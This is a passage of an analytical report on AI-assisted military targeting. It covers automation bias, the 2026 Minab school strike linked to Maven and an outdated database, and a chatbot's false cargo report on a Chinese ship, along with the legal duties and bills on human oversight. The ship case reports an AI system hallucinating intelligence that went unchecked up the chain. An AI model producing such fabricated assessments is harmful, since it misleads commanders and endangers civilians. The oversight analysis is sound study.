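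Commanders may also not have known when they were relying on a machine. The NZ Herald investigation found that reports to senior leaders did not indicate how the intelligence was derived. The soldiers in the experiment trusted the AI's recommendations less than human intelligence, which they could do because they knew the source of each. A commander who receives a list of names with no source can't make that distinction, and may trust a machine's output as much as human intelligence. Labelling each recommendation with its source would be a simple precaution, though it could also lead commanders to reject good ones.

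The machine seems to have made the decision emotionally easier for some officers. B. said that it "did it coldly. And that made it easier." This resembles the moral buffer that Cummings feared, but none of the three studies measured it. A soldier could believe that a machine's recommendation is no more reliable than a colleague's and still find it less troubling to approve.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could plant known errors among a replica system's recommendations and ask trained officers to use it for several full shifts. Some officers would have a daily target, and some would be told that a check had found the system 90% right. If officers with neither caught 50 of 100 planted errors and those with both caught 10, the target and the assurance would explain the difference between the laboratory results and the accounts from Gaza. If both groups caught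 50, direct orders to skip the checks would be the more likely explanation.

The IDF could settle more of the dispute by releasing its records of the cut-off in force each day, the time officers spent on each name and the share of names they rejected. The rejection rate would be especially useful alongside the results of the manual check. If 10 in every 100 recommendations were wrong and officers rejected only one, at least nine errors got through. That would show the review had failed, but investigators would still need the orders given at the time to tell whether the officers had trusted the machine too much or done as they were told.

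## The Minab school strike and the false report on a Chinese ship, 2026

Lavender rated people by patterns in their behaviour, which are hard for an officer to check. Two American errors in 2026 involved simpler facts about the use of a building and the cargo of a ship. On 28 February, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A US military database still listed the school as a military site. That spring, an intelligence report prepared with a chatbot falsely stated that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons, and US forces prepared to board it.

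### The strike on the school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The first strikes in the area came at about 10:45 on a Saturday morning, the start of the Iranian working week, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. At least six landed inside the base, and a seventh appears to have hit the school. Between 170 and 264 pupils were there, mostly girls aged 7 to 12, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*.

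Reported death tolls differ. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives two UN figures: a fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children, while a separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) also gives at least 157 dead, including 120 pupils and at least 26 staff, and at least 95 wounded. Just Security puts the toll at 165 or more, and Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* puts it at over 170. Brian Hudson notes in a commentary for Foreign Policy in Focus that Iranian authorities have given figures from 155 to more than 175.

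### An outdated database entry

The school building had once been part of the base. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. An outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017.

The US Defense Intelligence Agency maintains the database of potential targets. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, created the strike coordinates from the agency's outdated information, according to CNN reporting relayed by Newswav. The compound had entered the database well over ten years earlier, and analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. One of CNN's sources said officials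 knew within days how the mistake had happened, and that "it was obviously old info".

An intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The analyst's note was in a tool that wasn't linked to the target database, so it never reached the people planning the attack.

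Staff also had a later chance to catch the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes a review of planned targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and its sources say officials failed to recognise subtle changes at the site. It is not clear whether anyone reviewed this building in those last two days. Either reviewers missed a wall and a playground, or the procedure allowed a target to go forward unreviewed.

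### Maven's reported part in the strike

According to EconoTimes's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, people involved in the military's internal review said that the sites the Maven Smart System recommended for attack on the first day included the school, which was still labelled as an IRGC facility. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The system had also cut the time spent on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and to decisions that changed the team's role.

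Other anonymous officials doubted that the technology was to blame. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that an ordinary human mistake was more likely. Semafor's sources blamed the people who build target lists before a war, and argued that AI would probably not have made this error.

Very little of this is on the record.

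| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The incident "correlated" with a US attack | Admiral Cooper, head of Central Command, in testimony |
| A US airstrike hit the school with two cruise missiles | The UN fact-finding mission |
| A preliminary military inquiry found the United States responsible, probably because of outdated data | Anonymous officials |
| Maven recommended the site, and some staff trusted it too much | Anonymous people involved in the internal review |
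| New technology was probably not the cause | Anonymous officials, in March |

The anonymous accounts conflict less than they seem to. The entry was wrong before Maven used it, so the original mistake was human. Maven could still have compounded that mistake by turning the entry into a recommendation, which staff may have mistaken for a fresh assessment of the site.

The accounts don't establish how much automation bias contributed. Planners working without Maven would have drawn on the same database and might have approved the same target. In Goddard's review, many clinicians made the wrong decision even without the computer's bad advice. To separate the effect of automation bias from that of the outdated data, investigators would need to know how often Central Command's staff caught outdated entries before and after they had Maven. They would also need to know whether Maven showed the date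 of the entry beside the recommendation, in which case the staff ignored a visible warning, or whether the staff would have had to look for one.

The pace of the first day left little time to examine each target. The Decoder reports that Claude, an Anthropic language model used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. The New York Times describes a smaller role, in which Claude helped identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not create targets directly. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, cites Bloomberg for 1,000 targets struck. The two figures are round numbers from separate reports, and some of the targets struck may have come from older lists, so the match is not good evidence that commanders approved almost everything the system suggested. The rate fell later. Harding (2026), in *AI at war in Iran*, counts 5,500 strikes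 in the first 11 days, an average of 500 a day.

Checking every target would have been a large but feasible job. At half an hour each, 1,000 targets take 500 hours, or one ten-hour day for 50 analysts. Since the military builds such lists before a war, staff could have spread that work over weeks. Postponing the attack on one building would also have carried little military risk, because a building can't move. The IRGC might have emptied a real military building after the first wave, but planners could have hit the rest of the base on time and left out this one building until someone had looked at a recent picture.

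### An unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon launched an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, members of Congress called for the findings to be published, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Representative Jason Crow wrote to the defence secretary on 13 October asking for a release date by the 26th. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November midterm elections.

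By early December there was no report that the Pentagon had published the inquiry. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, which EconoTimes notes was his own assessment. Confirming it would settle little, because nobody has reported that Maven ordered the attack. It is still unknown what that person checked, and only the inquiry's records are likely to show it.

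### Changes to Maven after the strike

In September, Bloomberg reported that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to the system. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* summarises them. Maven can now reassess the intelligence underlying a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military has added more open-source (publicly available) intelligence to show civilian activity near targets. It has also strengthened its procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before commanders authorise strikes.

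A flag from Maven informs an analyst but does not stop a strike. Pentagon officials stress that the system does not select or remove targets on its own, and that commanders make the decisions. A flagged building stays on the list until a person removes it. Suppose Maven flags 50 of the next day's 1,000 targets, and ten analysts each take 20 minutes per case. They need an hour and 40 minutes to review all 50. If they have only an hour, they review 30, and the other 20 go forward without anyone having reviewed the warning, unless the command has a rule that holds them back. None of the reported software changes adds such a rule, although the stronger review procedures may.

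The choice between a flag and an automatic hold depends on how often the flags are wrong. If Maven flagged 400 of 1,000 targets and only five were civilian, an automatic hold would remove much of a day's plan to save those five. That might still be the right choice for fixed buildings, but people could die if a hold delayed a strike on a launcher that was about to fire. A command could apply the hold to buildings and send flags on moving targets straight to an officer.

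Maven also can't correct the authoritative database. If it finds that a barracks has become a clinic, it can warn the analyst using it, but the entry stays the same until the people responsible for the database change it. There is a good argument for this limit, because many commands and systems use the same records and any mistake the software wrote into them would spread to all of them. An adversary who learned that Maven read public maps could also label an arms store as a school on those maps to have it removed as a target.

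The drawback is that a correct warning can stay in one system, as the analyst's note did in 2019. One planner might see the flag and drop the target, while another might pull the same entry a month later in software that never received the flag. The military could reduce this risk without letting Maven rewrite anything. Maven could attach a provisional warning to the shared record, visible to every user, and the Defense Intelligence Agency could have a deadline to confirm or reject it.

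Maven may not judge buildings reliably by sight. In Pentagon data reported by Bloomberg in 2024 and repeated by Air Force Times, it identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has changed considerably since then, and combining maps, images and records is a different task from naming an object in a picture. Still, analysts would be making an omission error if they treated the absence of a flag as proof that a building is military.

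### Airwars' study of Maven in Somalia

The Pentagon began using Maven years before the Iran war, so its effect on civilians could in principle show up in older records. Airwars, a group that documents civilian harm, looked for that effect in *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published jointly with The Intercept in November 2026. The study relies on the journalist Katrina Manson's reporting that Maven's image-recognition software reached the Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars already had records of alleged US strikes in Somalia going back to 2007, so it compared the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports the figures.

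| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. Before Maven, there were 0.39 deaths per strike. At that rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a rise to 0.52 deaths per strike. Maven could have caused part of either change, since faster analysis can help a military carry out more strikes, but these figures don't establish that it did.

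The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could also be due to chance. The share rose from one in seven of 64 strikes (about 9) to one in five of 153 (about 31). With numbers this small, a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 17. Deaths per strike are even less stable, because a single strike on a crowded place can change the average.

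A policy change is an obvious alternative explanation. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where strikes no longer had to meet an earlier standard of near certainty. Looser rules would probably increase the number of strikes and the harm from each. The study has no comparison area where the rules changed but Maven was absent, and the military has not disclosed which strikes used the software. The Intercept acknowledged that other factors contributed and called it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in a large enough sample of cases.

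The study therefore gives little support to the idea that Maven caused more deaths. It is more useful against advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, argues that there is no evidence for these claims. The Somali figures are consistent with that, though they can't rule out that harm would have risen further without the software.

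One case in the study shows how an error can happen. During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that the US military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor, said the people inside were farm workers on their way home. The attack killed his two friends and took off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

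If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road, and the mistake was deciding that the people in it were hostile. A 99% confidence score for "vehicle" could have been justified, so a low-confidence trigger would not have helped. The commander also had a raid under way 300 metres from the vehicle, and waiting could have exposed his troops to an attack. At Minab, the school posed no comparable danger to anyone.

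### The false report on a Chinese ship

The second incident became public on 18 September 2026, when CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). During the war with Iran, a report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to intercept the ship.

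An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii had asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo manifest. *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), a blog post relaying CNN's story, gives the most detailed account of what followed. The chatbot combined public shipping data with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and answered that the cargo was nuclear. The analyst then used AI again to turn that answer into a standard intelligence report, which went up the chain of command.

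Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air. Officials called off the operation after determining that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One of CNN's anonymous sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". That was one person's judgment, and nobody knows how China would have responded to a boarding.

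Brittiney V writes that officials looked into the report and found that the identification was a hallucination, a false statement that a language model makes up. Keating points out that CNN's account leaves unclear how they discovered this. Someone may have followed a procedure that required checking the source, or a sceptical officer may have asked to see the manifest. A required check would probably catch the next such report, but relying on an officer's suspicion might not. The ship's actual cargo and destination are also unknown, and Central Command had no immediate comment.

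Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. The term fits the analyst, who seems to have accepted the chatbot's answer without checking it against the manifest, but it fits the later readers less well because they received what looked like an ordinary intelligence report. If the report did not disclose the chatbot's role, they were trusting a colleague's work rather than a machine's. Commanders in Gaza reportedly had the same problem with reports that did not state how staff had derived the intelligence. Training officers to be wary of AI would not help if they cannot tell when they are reading its output.

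Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now studies crisis simulations at Stanford, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who don't question where their data come from. In her view, AI makes it easier to feel confident in an assessment while seeing less of what it is based on. The second use of AI probably added to this effect, because readers are more likely to question a rough answer in a chat window than a finished report in the usual format.

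### Which triggers could have caught the errors

A confidence threshold would probably not have triggered a pause at Minab. The database listed the site as belonging to the IRGC, and the building was exactly where the entry placed it, next to a real naval base. The target therefore matched the record perfectly, and software that took the record as true would have based its confidence on that match.

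A record can become less reliable with age while its score stays the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an entry has a 95% chance of being right when an analyst writes it, and that 2% of listed military sites pass into civilian use each year. After ten years, the chance that the entry is still right is 0.95 × 0.98¹⁰, or about 78%, but software that ignores the date still reports 95%. In the worked example with a referral cost of 10, the system should refer any target with a probability between 0.50 and 0.90. It would therefore recommend an attack based on the reported 95%, although it should refer a target at 78%.

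The same numbers could be used to set an age limit. The true probability falls below 0.90 after about two years and eight months, so a person should review any entry that nobody has checked for that long. An age limit requires only a date and a rough idea of how often sites change, not a confidence estimate from the software. It would have stopped the Minab entry, which had gone unchecked for far longer.

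An age limit has drawbacks, though. If 600 of 1,000 entries are past the limit, renewing them takes 300 hours at half an hour each. Staff under pressure might also renew an entry without looking at a new image, so the limit should be measured from the latest observation of the site, not the latest edit to the record. An age limit also can't catch a site that changed last month if its entry is still within the limit.

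A second-source rule can close that gap by requiring recent evidence that did not come from the database. A recent satellite picture or a public map might have shown the school, but an older list copied from the same entry would have repeated the mistake. Even with the rule, an analyst might look at a new picture and see a building beside a naval base without recognizing it as a school.

| Trigger | The school in Minab | The Chinese ship |
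|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Probably silent, because the entry expressed no doubt | Probably silent once the answer had become a standard report |
| Limit on data age | Fires, because the entry was more than ten years old | Silent if the shipping data were current |
| Second independent source | Fires if staff must find recent evidence of the building's use | Fires if someone must read the manifest without the chatbot |
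| Disagreement between sources | Fires only if the analyst's 2019 note reaches the system | Fires only if something compares the report with the manifest |
| High stakes | Silent, because the database showed no school | Fires, because the ship was Chinese |

In the ship case, the second source has to be independent of the chatbot as well as of the first source. A rule that only counted sources might have passed the false report, because it drew on both shipping data and intercepted communications. But the same chatbot had processed both, and the error was the supposed link between them. A person with the original manifest could have checked the cargo separately.

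The claim was also unlikely to begin with. When real cases are rare, most alerts can be false, as with the drone detectors. If one ship in 1,000 carries nuclear components, and a chatbot correctly classifies 99% of the ships that carry them and 99% of those that don't, only about 9% of the ships it flags will be carrying them.

The high-stakes trigger would have fired for the ship, but escalation alone might not have exposed the error. The report had already gone up the chain of command, and armed personnel were preparing to act on it. Sending it to an even more senior officer would have added another approval but no new evidence. Somebody caught the error by examining the report itself.

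There was time to check the manifest sooner. A cargo ship at 15 knots covers 360 nautical miles in a day, and the US military can follow it the whole way. Unless the ship was about to reach port, waiting for the check would have done very little harm. Commanders could have readied the boarding team in the meantime, much as Strategic Air Command started its bombers' engines in 1980 while officers checked the warning. Sending aircraft towards a Chinese vessel may not be such a harmless precaution, because the crew and the Chinese government might see them coming.

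## Legal duties to suspend an attack or seek human input

The law of war requires commanders to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military, whether or not the software has a built-in halt. States agreed on this rule in 1977, and much of the current argument is about how it applies when a program flags a doubtful target or fails to flag one.

### The duty in Article 57

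Article 57 of the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), usually called Additional Protocol I, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also take all feasible precautions to avoid or minimise harm to civilians, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection (as a hospital does), or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

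Under other articles, attackers who are in doubt must treat a person as a civilian, and must presume that a building normally used by civilians, such as a house or school, is not in military use. The US Navy's 1991 training manual instructed sailors to do the opposite and assume that an unidentified contact was an enemy if time was short. But the treaty gives no figure for how much doubt is enough, so it can't supply the threshold missing from Chow's rule.

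Attackers may have little time to meet the duty to suspend an attack. In 1999, a NATO aircraft fired a camera-guided bomb at a railway bridge at Grdelica, in Serbia, and a passenger train came into view too late for the officer guiding the bomb to steer it away. Although he then knew that a train was on the bridge, he aimed a second bomb at the other end and hit the train again. At least ten people died. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reported that it was divided over whether the second bomb was reckless, but it recommended against an investigation.

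### Which states are bound

More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, including Britain, France, Russia and China. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign, so the treaty binds none of the three states that began fighting in February 2026.

Customary law, which grows out of what states do and accept as binding, applies to all states. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has compiled a list of customary rules and matches Article 57 with rules 15 to 21, of which rule 19 covers cancelling an attack. Rule 19's wording is slightly weaker than the treaty's, since it requires each side to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack. The United States has criticised the methods behind the list, but its military manual also requires feasible precautions. In 2023 the Pentagon revised that manual to require commanders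 to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. An old database entry counts as such information, so the presumption would not have protected the school in Minab unless someone had doubted the entry.

When Britain ratified the treaty, it added the condition that the duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies only to those with the authority and the practical possibility to do so. Under that condition, an analyst who sees a warning but can't stop the strike would not breach the duty by failing to stop it. If the commander who could stop it never sees the warning, the duty may not apply to anyone when it matters.

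### What is feasible when software sets the pace

Britain and several other states define "feasible" as practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. The ICRC lists considerations such as protecting the attacker's own forces, the available alternatives, and the need to save certain weapons for more important or riskier targets. The Patriot crew in 2003 had about a minute and believed a missile was coming at them, so they could feasibly check very little, whereas a staff planning a strike on a building can check much more.

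The duty is hard to apply when a command runs short of time because it chose to attack quickly. Just Security reports that US forces selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times as many as they could have processed before Maven. A staff that has time to spend five hours on each of 100 targets can spend only half an hour on each of 1,000. If the law requires only the checks that are feasible in the time left after a commander has set the pace, buying faster software reduces the checking required.

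Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) rejects that reading, arguing that an army that deliberately shortens the time for verification can't use the lack of time as an excuse. The argument seems right for fixed targets, which staff can check before a war begins, but is weaker for targets that appear during the fighting. A slower first day might also have given Iran time to move or fire its missiles, and an attacker can legitimately consider the safety of its own forces. That justifies striking missile launchers quickly, but not rushing a strike on an office block on the same list.

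### When a software warning makes an error apparent

A software warning rarely proves that a target is civilian. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 buildings on a target list have passed into civilian use, and that the software flags 16 of these along with 98 of the 980 that are still military. A flagged building then has a 14% chance of being civilian. Since it is probably still military, it would be hard to call the error apparent. But checking all 114 flagged buildings at half an hour each takes 57 hours, or one day for six analysts, which is clearly feasible. The flag therefore triggers the duty to verify first, and the duty to cancel follows if the check finds that the building is in civilian use, for example as a school.

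Chow's rule leads to the same conclusion. With the losses in the worked example, attacking at an 86% probability is slightly better than dismissing the target, but referring the case is better than either. A commander who attacks a flagged building without the check has passed over the option with the lowest expected loss, even if the probability favoured attacking over dismissing the target.

Courts have judged commanders by what a reasonable person would have understood, so "apparent" doesn't depend only on what the officer noticed. In the Galić case (2003), the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person, "making reasonable use of the information available", would have expected excessive civilian harm. By that standard, an officer who clicks past a flag out of habit can't plead that he never took it in. Automation bias may explain the mistake but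 would be a poor defence if opening the photograph would have revealed the playground.

The standard also applies when the software raises no flag. Diakonia's *IHL principle of precautions in attack* explains that the parties can't rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must account for changes on the ground. In the example, the software missed four of the 20 civilian buildings, so the absence of a flag does not count as verification.

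The Minab strike raises a further difficulty, because knowledge can be spread across an organisation. Just Security writes that, according to the latest reporting, commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike. If those warnings were about the building that was hit, the case for a breach is strong. A general warning that much of the database was old would not have made it apparent that one entry was a school, but it would have been a strong reason to recheck the entries.

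Individuals may escape blame even when an organisation has clearly failed. In May 1999, NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The planners believed it was a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases that should have revealed the mistake did not have the embassy's current address. The committee that examined the Grdelica bombing advised against holding either the aircrew or senior leaders responsible for the embassy bombing, because others had given the aircrew the wrong target and another agency had given the leaders wrong information. The same reasoning could excuse everyone who handled a recommendation from an AI-DSS. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose naming one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target. To do more than take the blame, that person would need access to the underlying sources and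 the power to delay the attack.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has an explicit rule on when autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must halt. Testing must show that a weapon completes its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operators intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or obtain further operator input before continuing. For example, a drone ordered to attack radars in one valley for 30 minutes must end its attack or obtain operator input if the time runs out or the radar turns out to be in the next valley.

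The rule covers a weapon that operates outside its limits, but not one that makes an error within them. The false missile track of April 2003 appeared in the area the Patriot batteries were defending, while they were supposed to be on guard, so such a rule would probably not have prevented the shot. The rule also doesn't specify how the operator must respond to a request for input, so an operator who always answers "continue" complies with it.

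The directive covers weapon systems, so none of this applies to software that only recommends targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software-driven chain from detection to attack as a weapon system. The directive would then cover such software, but the halt rule would need rewriting, because an AI-DSS has no engagement to end. An equivalent rule would require the software to withhold a recommendation, or refer it to a person, when the data fall outside the conditions for which the military tested it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want lawyers to review each AI-DSS before use, treating it as a "means or method of warfare", a category that requires legal review under Additional Protocol I.

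CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised version appears to have become public by early December. The new version could be looser, since *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) says the memorandum orders a sweeping revision of Biden-era guardrails on military AI.

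### International commitments on automation bias

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. The declaration is not legally binding. It explicitly covers decision-support systems, and endorsing states commit to training the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. They also commit to safeguards such as the ability to deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

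The experiments give limited support to the training commitment, since teaching students about commission errors reduced those errors but left many. The deactivation commitment would not help when software recommends a school as a target because its database lists the building as a barracks. The software is then working as its designers intended, so nobody watching for unintended behaviour would switch it off.

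The draft text that states negotiated in 2025 and 2026 in the UN talks on autonomous weapons also addresses automation bias. It treats measures against this bias, along with operator training, as part of keeping human judgement and control over the use of force. But the talks concern weapons that can select and engage a target without further human action, which excludes most AI-DSS. States also decide by consensus in these talks, so one state can block a binding text.

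In a 2025 submission to the UN secretary-general, the Red Cross recommended reviews after operations, and retesting or suspending AI systems when concerns arise about their reliability, safety or legality, according to Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). Article 57 requires a commander to stop one attack, whereas suspending a system would also keep it out of later attacks. Suspension suits an error like an outdated database, which can put many wrong buildings on a target list at once.

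Hudson wants Congress to turn the idea into law. Under his proposal, credible evidence of grave civilian harm would lead to a temporary suspension of the system in comparable missions, an independent review and a public explanation. He borrows from software engineering, where some teams stop releasing new versions of a service once its failures exceed an agreed limit, called an error budget.

Hudson reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran, so suspending it everywhere would have halted much of the campaign or sent staff back to slower methods, which have their own errors. "Comparable missions" is therefore the most important phrase in his proposal. After Minab, for example, a command could have stopped using Maven's recommendations for strikes on buildings with old database entries while still using them against missile launchers. An enemy might also fake evidence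 of civilian deaths to get a system suspended, so someone independent of the command that carried out the strike would have to assess the evidence quickly.

### The 2027 US defence bill

Congress used the annual defence bill to address AI-supported targeting, though the House and Senate took different approaches. A directive alone is a weak safeguard, because the executive can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise it without Congress, as one interviewee told Small Wars Journal (2026).

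Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would require the Pentagon to update its policies, including Directive 3000.09, within a year to cover AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions on the use of force. This would close the gap that Rosen and Anderson-Samways identified, but the section leaves most of the policies' content to the Pentagon. The Senate committee's version specifies more of the requirements itself, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly added a provision meant to keep lethal force under human authority, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

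| | House version | Senate committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | The Pentagon sets "realistic and combat-effective" requirements for intervention and override | Operators must be able to supervise the system, and to intervene or terminate |
| Failure | The Pentagon sets rules for reducing risk in systems with temporary approval | Fail-safe mechanisms must allow manual control |
| Records | The Pentagon sets requirements for auditing and tracing decisions | Systems must keep the data and logic behind target selection |
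| Incidents | A programme to report and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
| Nuclear weapons | Not covered in section 1513 | No AI in a decision to launch or detonate |

Neither version would require a pause after a wrongful strike. Under the House text, the Pentagon would not have to suspend any current operation, activity or programme while it writes the new policies, so existing AI-DSS could run for up to a year without them. The Pentagon would have to report to Congress twice a year on which systems it had approved, restricted or suspended, but this requirement would not oblige it to suspend any.

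The Senate's record-keeping rule may be the most useful of these provisions. It would help investigators of a strike like the one in Minab establish how a wrong entry became a recommendation. A near-miss repository would also record cases like the false report on the Chinese ship, which caused no deaths and became public only through the press.

A separate House bill, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This comes closest to the second-source rule, but the database that listed the Minab school as a military site was also a non-AI source. An analyst could have checked Maven's recommendation against it, found a perfect match and met the bill's requirement. The source needs to be recent and independent of whatever the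 software used, which matters much more than whether AI produced it.

Oliverio reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The experiments support this warning. Requirements to supervise, intervene and override give a person the means to stop an attack, but the students in the flight simulator often failed to use theirs. A bill could address this by requiring the Pentagon to measure how many planted errors its reviewers catch.

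Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) reports that the full House and the Senate committee had each passed a version of the bill by October. Negotiators then produced a compromise, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December. The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) reports that the compromise sets no limits on the war with Iran. The compromise was not yet law on 8 December, and the negotiators may have changed or dropped the AI provisions from either version.

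### Fixed limits on civilian harm

The rules described so far all depend on somebody noticing an error or exercising judgement. Yuval Shany, an international lawyer, and Yahli Shereshevsky, who co-wrote *Black Box Warfare*, have proposed fixed limits on civilian harm in AI-assisted strikes. Such limits do not depend on an officer being alert or unbiased, and outsiders can check whether a command kept to them.

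The reason for treating AI-assisted strikes differently is their number. Commanders must weigh civilian harm against military advantage separately for each attack, and the law has no rule about the total. If every strike in Shereshevsky's comparison of human and software targeting was lawful and killed one civilian, switching to software would raise the deaths from 100 a year to about 18,000. Any per-strike limit above zero would allow this increase, whereas a limit on total civilian deaths over a month or a campaign would prevent it by forcing commanders to choose which targets were worth attacking.

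The first objection is that the law omits numerical limits by design. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* notes that neither the Geneva Conventions nor humanitarian law more widely sets a threshold for civilian casualties, which leaves the decision to military judgement. A fixed limit can't take account of what a strike would achieve. If the limit is five and a strike expected to kill six civilians would destroy a launcher about to kill 50, obeying the limit would result in 44 more deaths than striking. A monthly limit has the same problem when a command has used up its allowance and then meets an urgent target.

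Officers can also come to treat a limit as permission. An officer with a limit of 15 civilians per strike, like the one that +972's sources described and the IDF denies, may stop asking whether a strike expected to kill 12 is justified. The existing duty to avoid excessive harm would still apply below the limit, but comparing an estimate with a number is much easier than weighing it against a military advantage.

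The estimate of civilian deaths may be wrong. If a command's software predicts half the true number of deaths on average, a limit of five expected deaths permits strikes that kill ten. In Minab, the database listed the building as military, so planners would have expected few or no civilian deaths. No limit on expected harm would have stopped that strike. A limit on confirmed deaths would have taken effect only after the strike, much like Hudson's stop rule.

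An AI-assisted strike is also hard to define. If the definition includes any strike that Maven supported, the limit covers nearly the whole US campaign in Iran. A narrower definition would encourage staff to avoid the limit by using older methods for risky strikes, and those methods may be less accurate.

These objections are stronger against an absolute ban than against a limit that refers the decision to a higher authority. Air Force doctrine already refers decisions on "sensitive" targets this way, so commanders are used to working with such numbers. Extending that practice to the running total of civilian deaths would make someone outside the command consider, after the hundredth death in a month, whether the remaining targets were worth the harm to civilians. The launcher about to fire could still do so if approval from above came in time.

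## Proposals to build pauses and handovers into military systems

The law of war requires commanders to stop a mistaken attack, but it leaves armed forces to work out how software should help them do it. Several writers have proposed mechanisms that would hold, refer or cancel an attack automatically. An opposing view is that a person who steps in at the last moment is the least reliable safeguard in combat, so the important choices should come earlier.

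### A check outside the model

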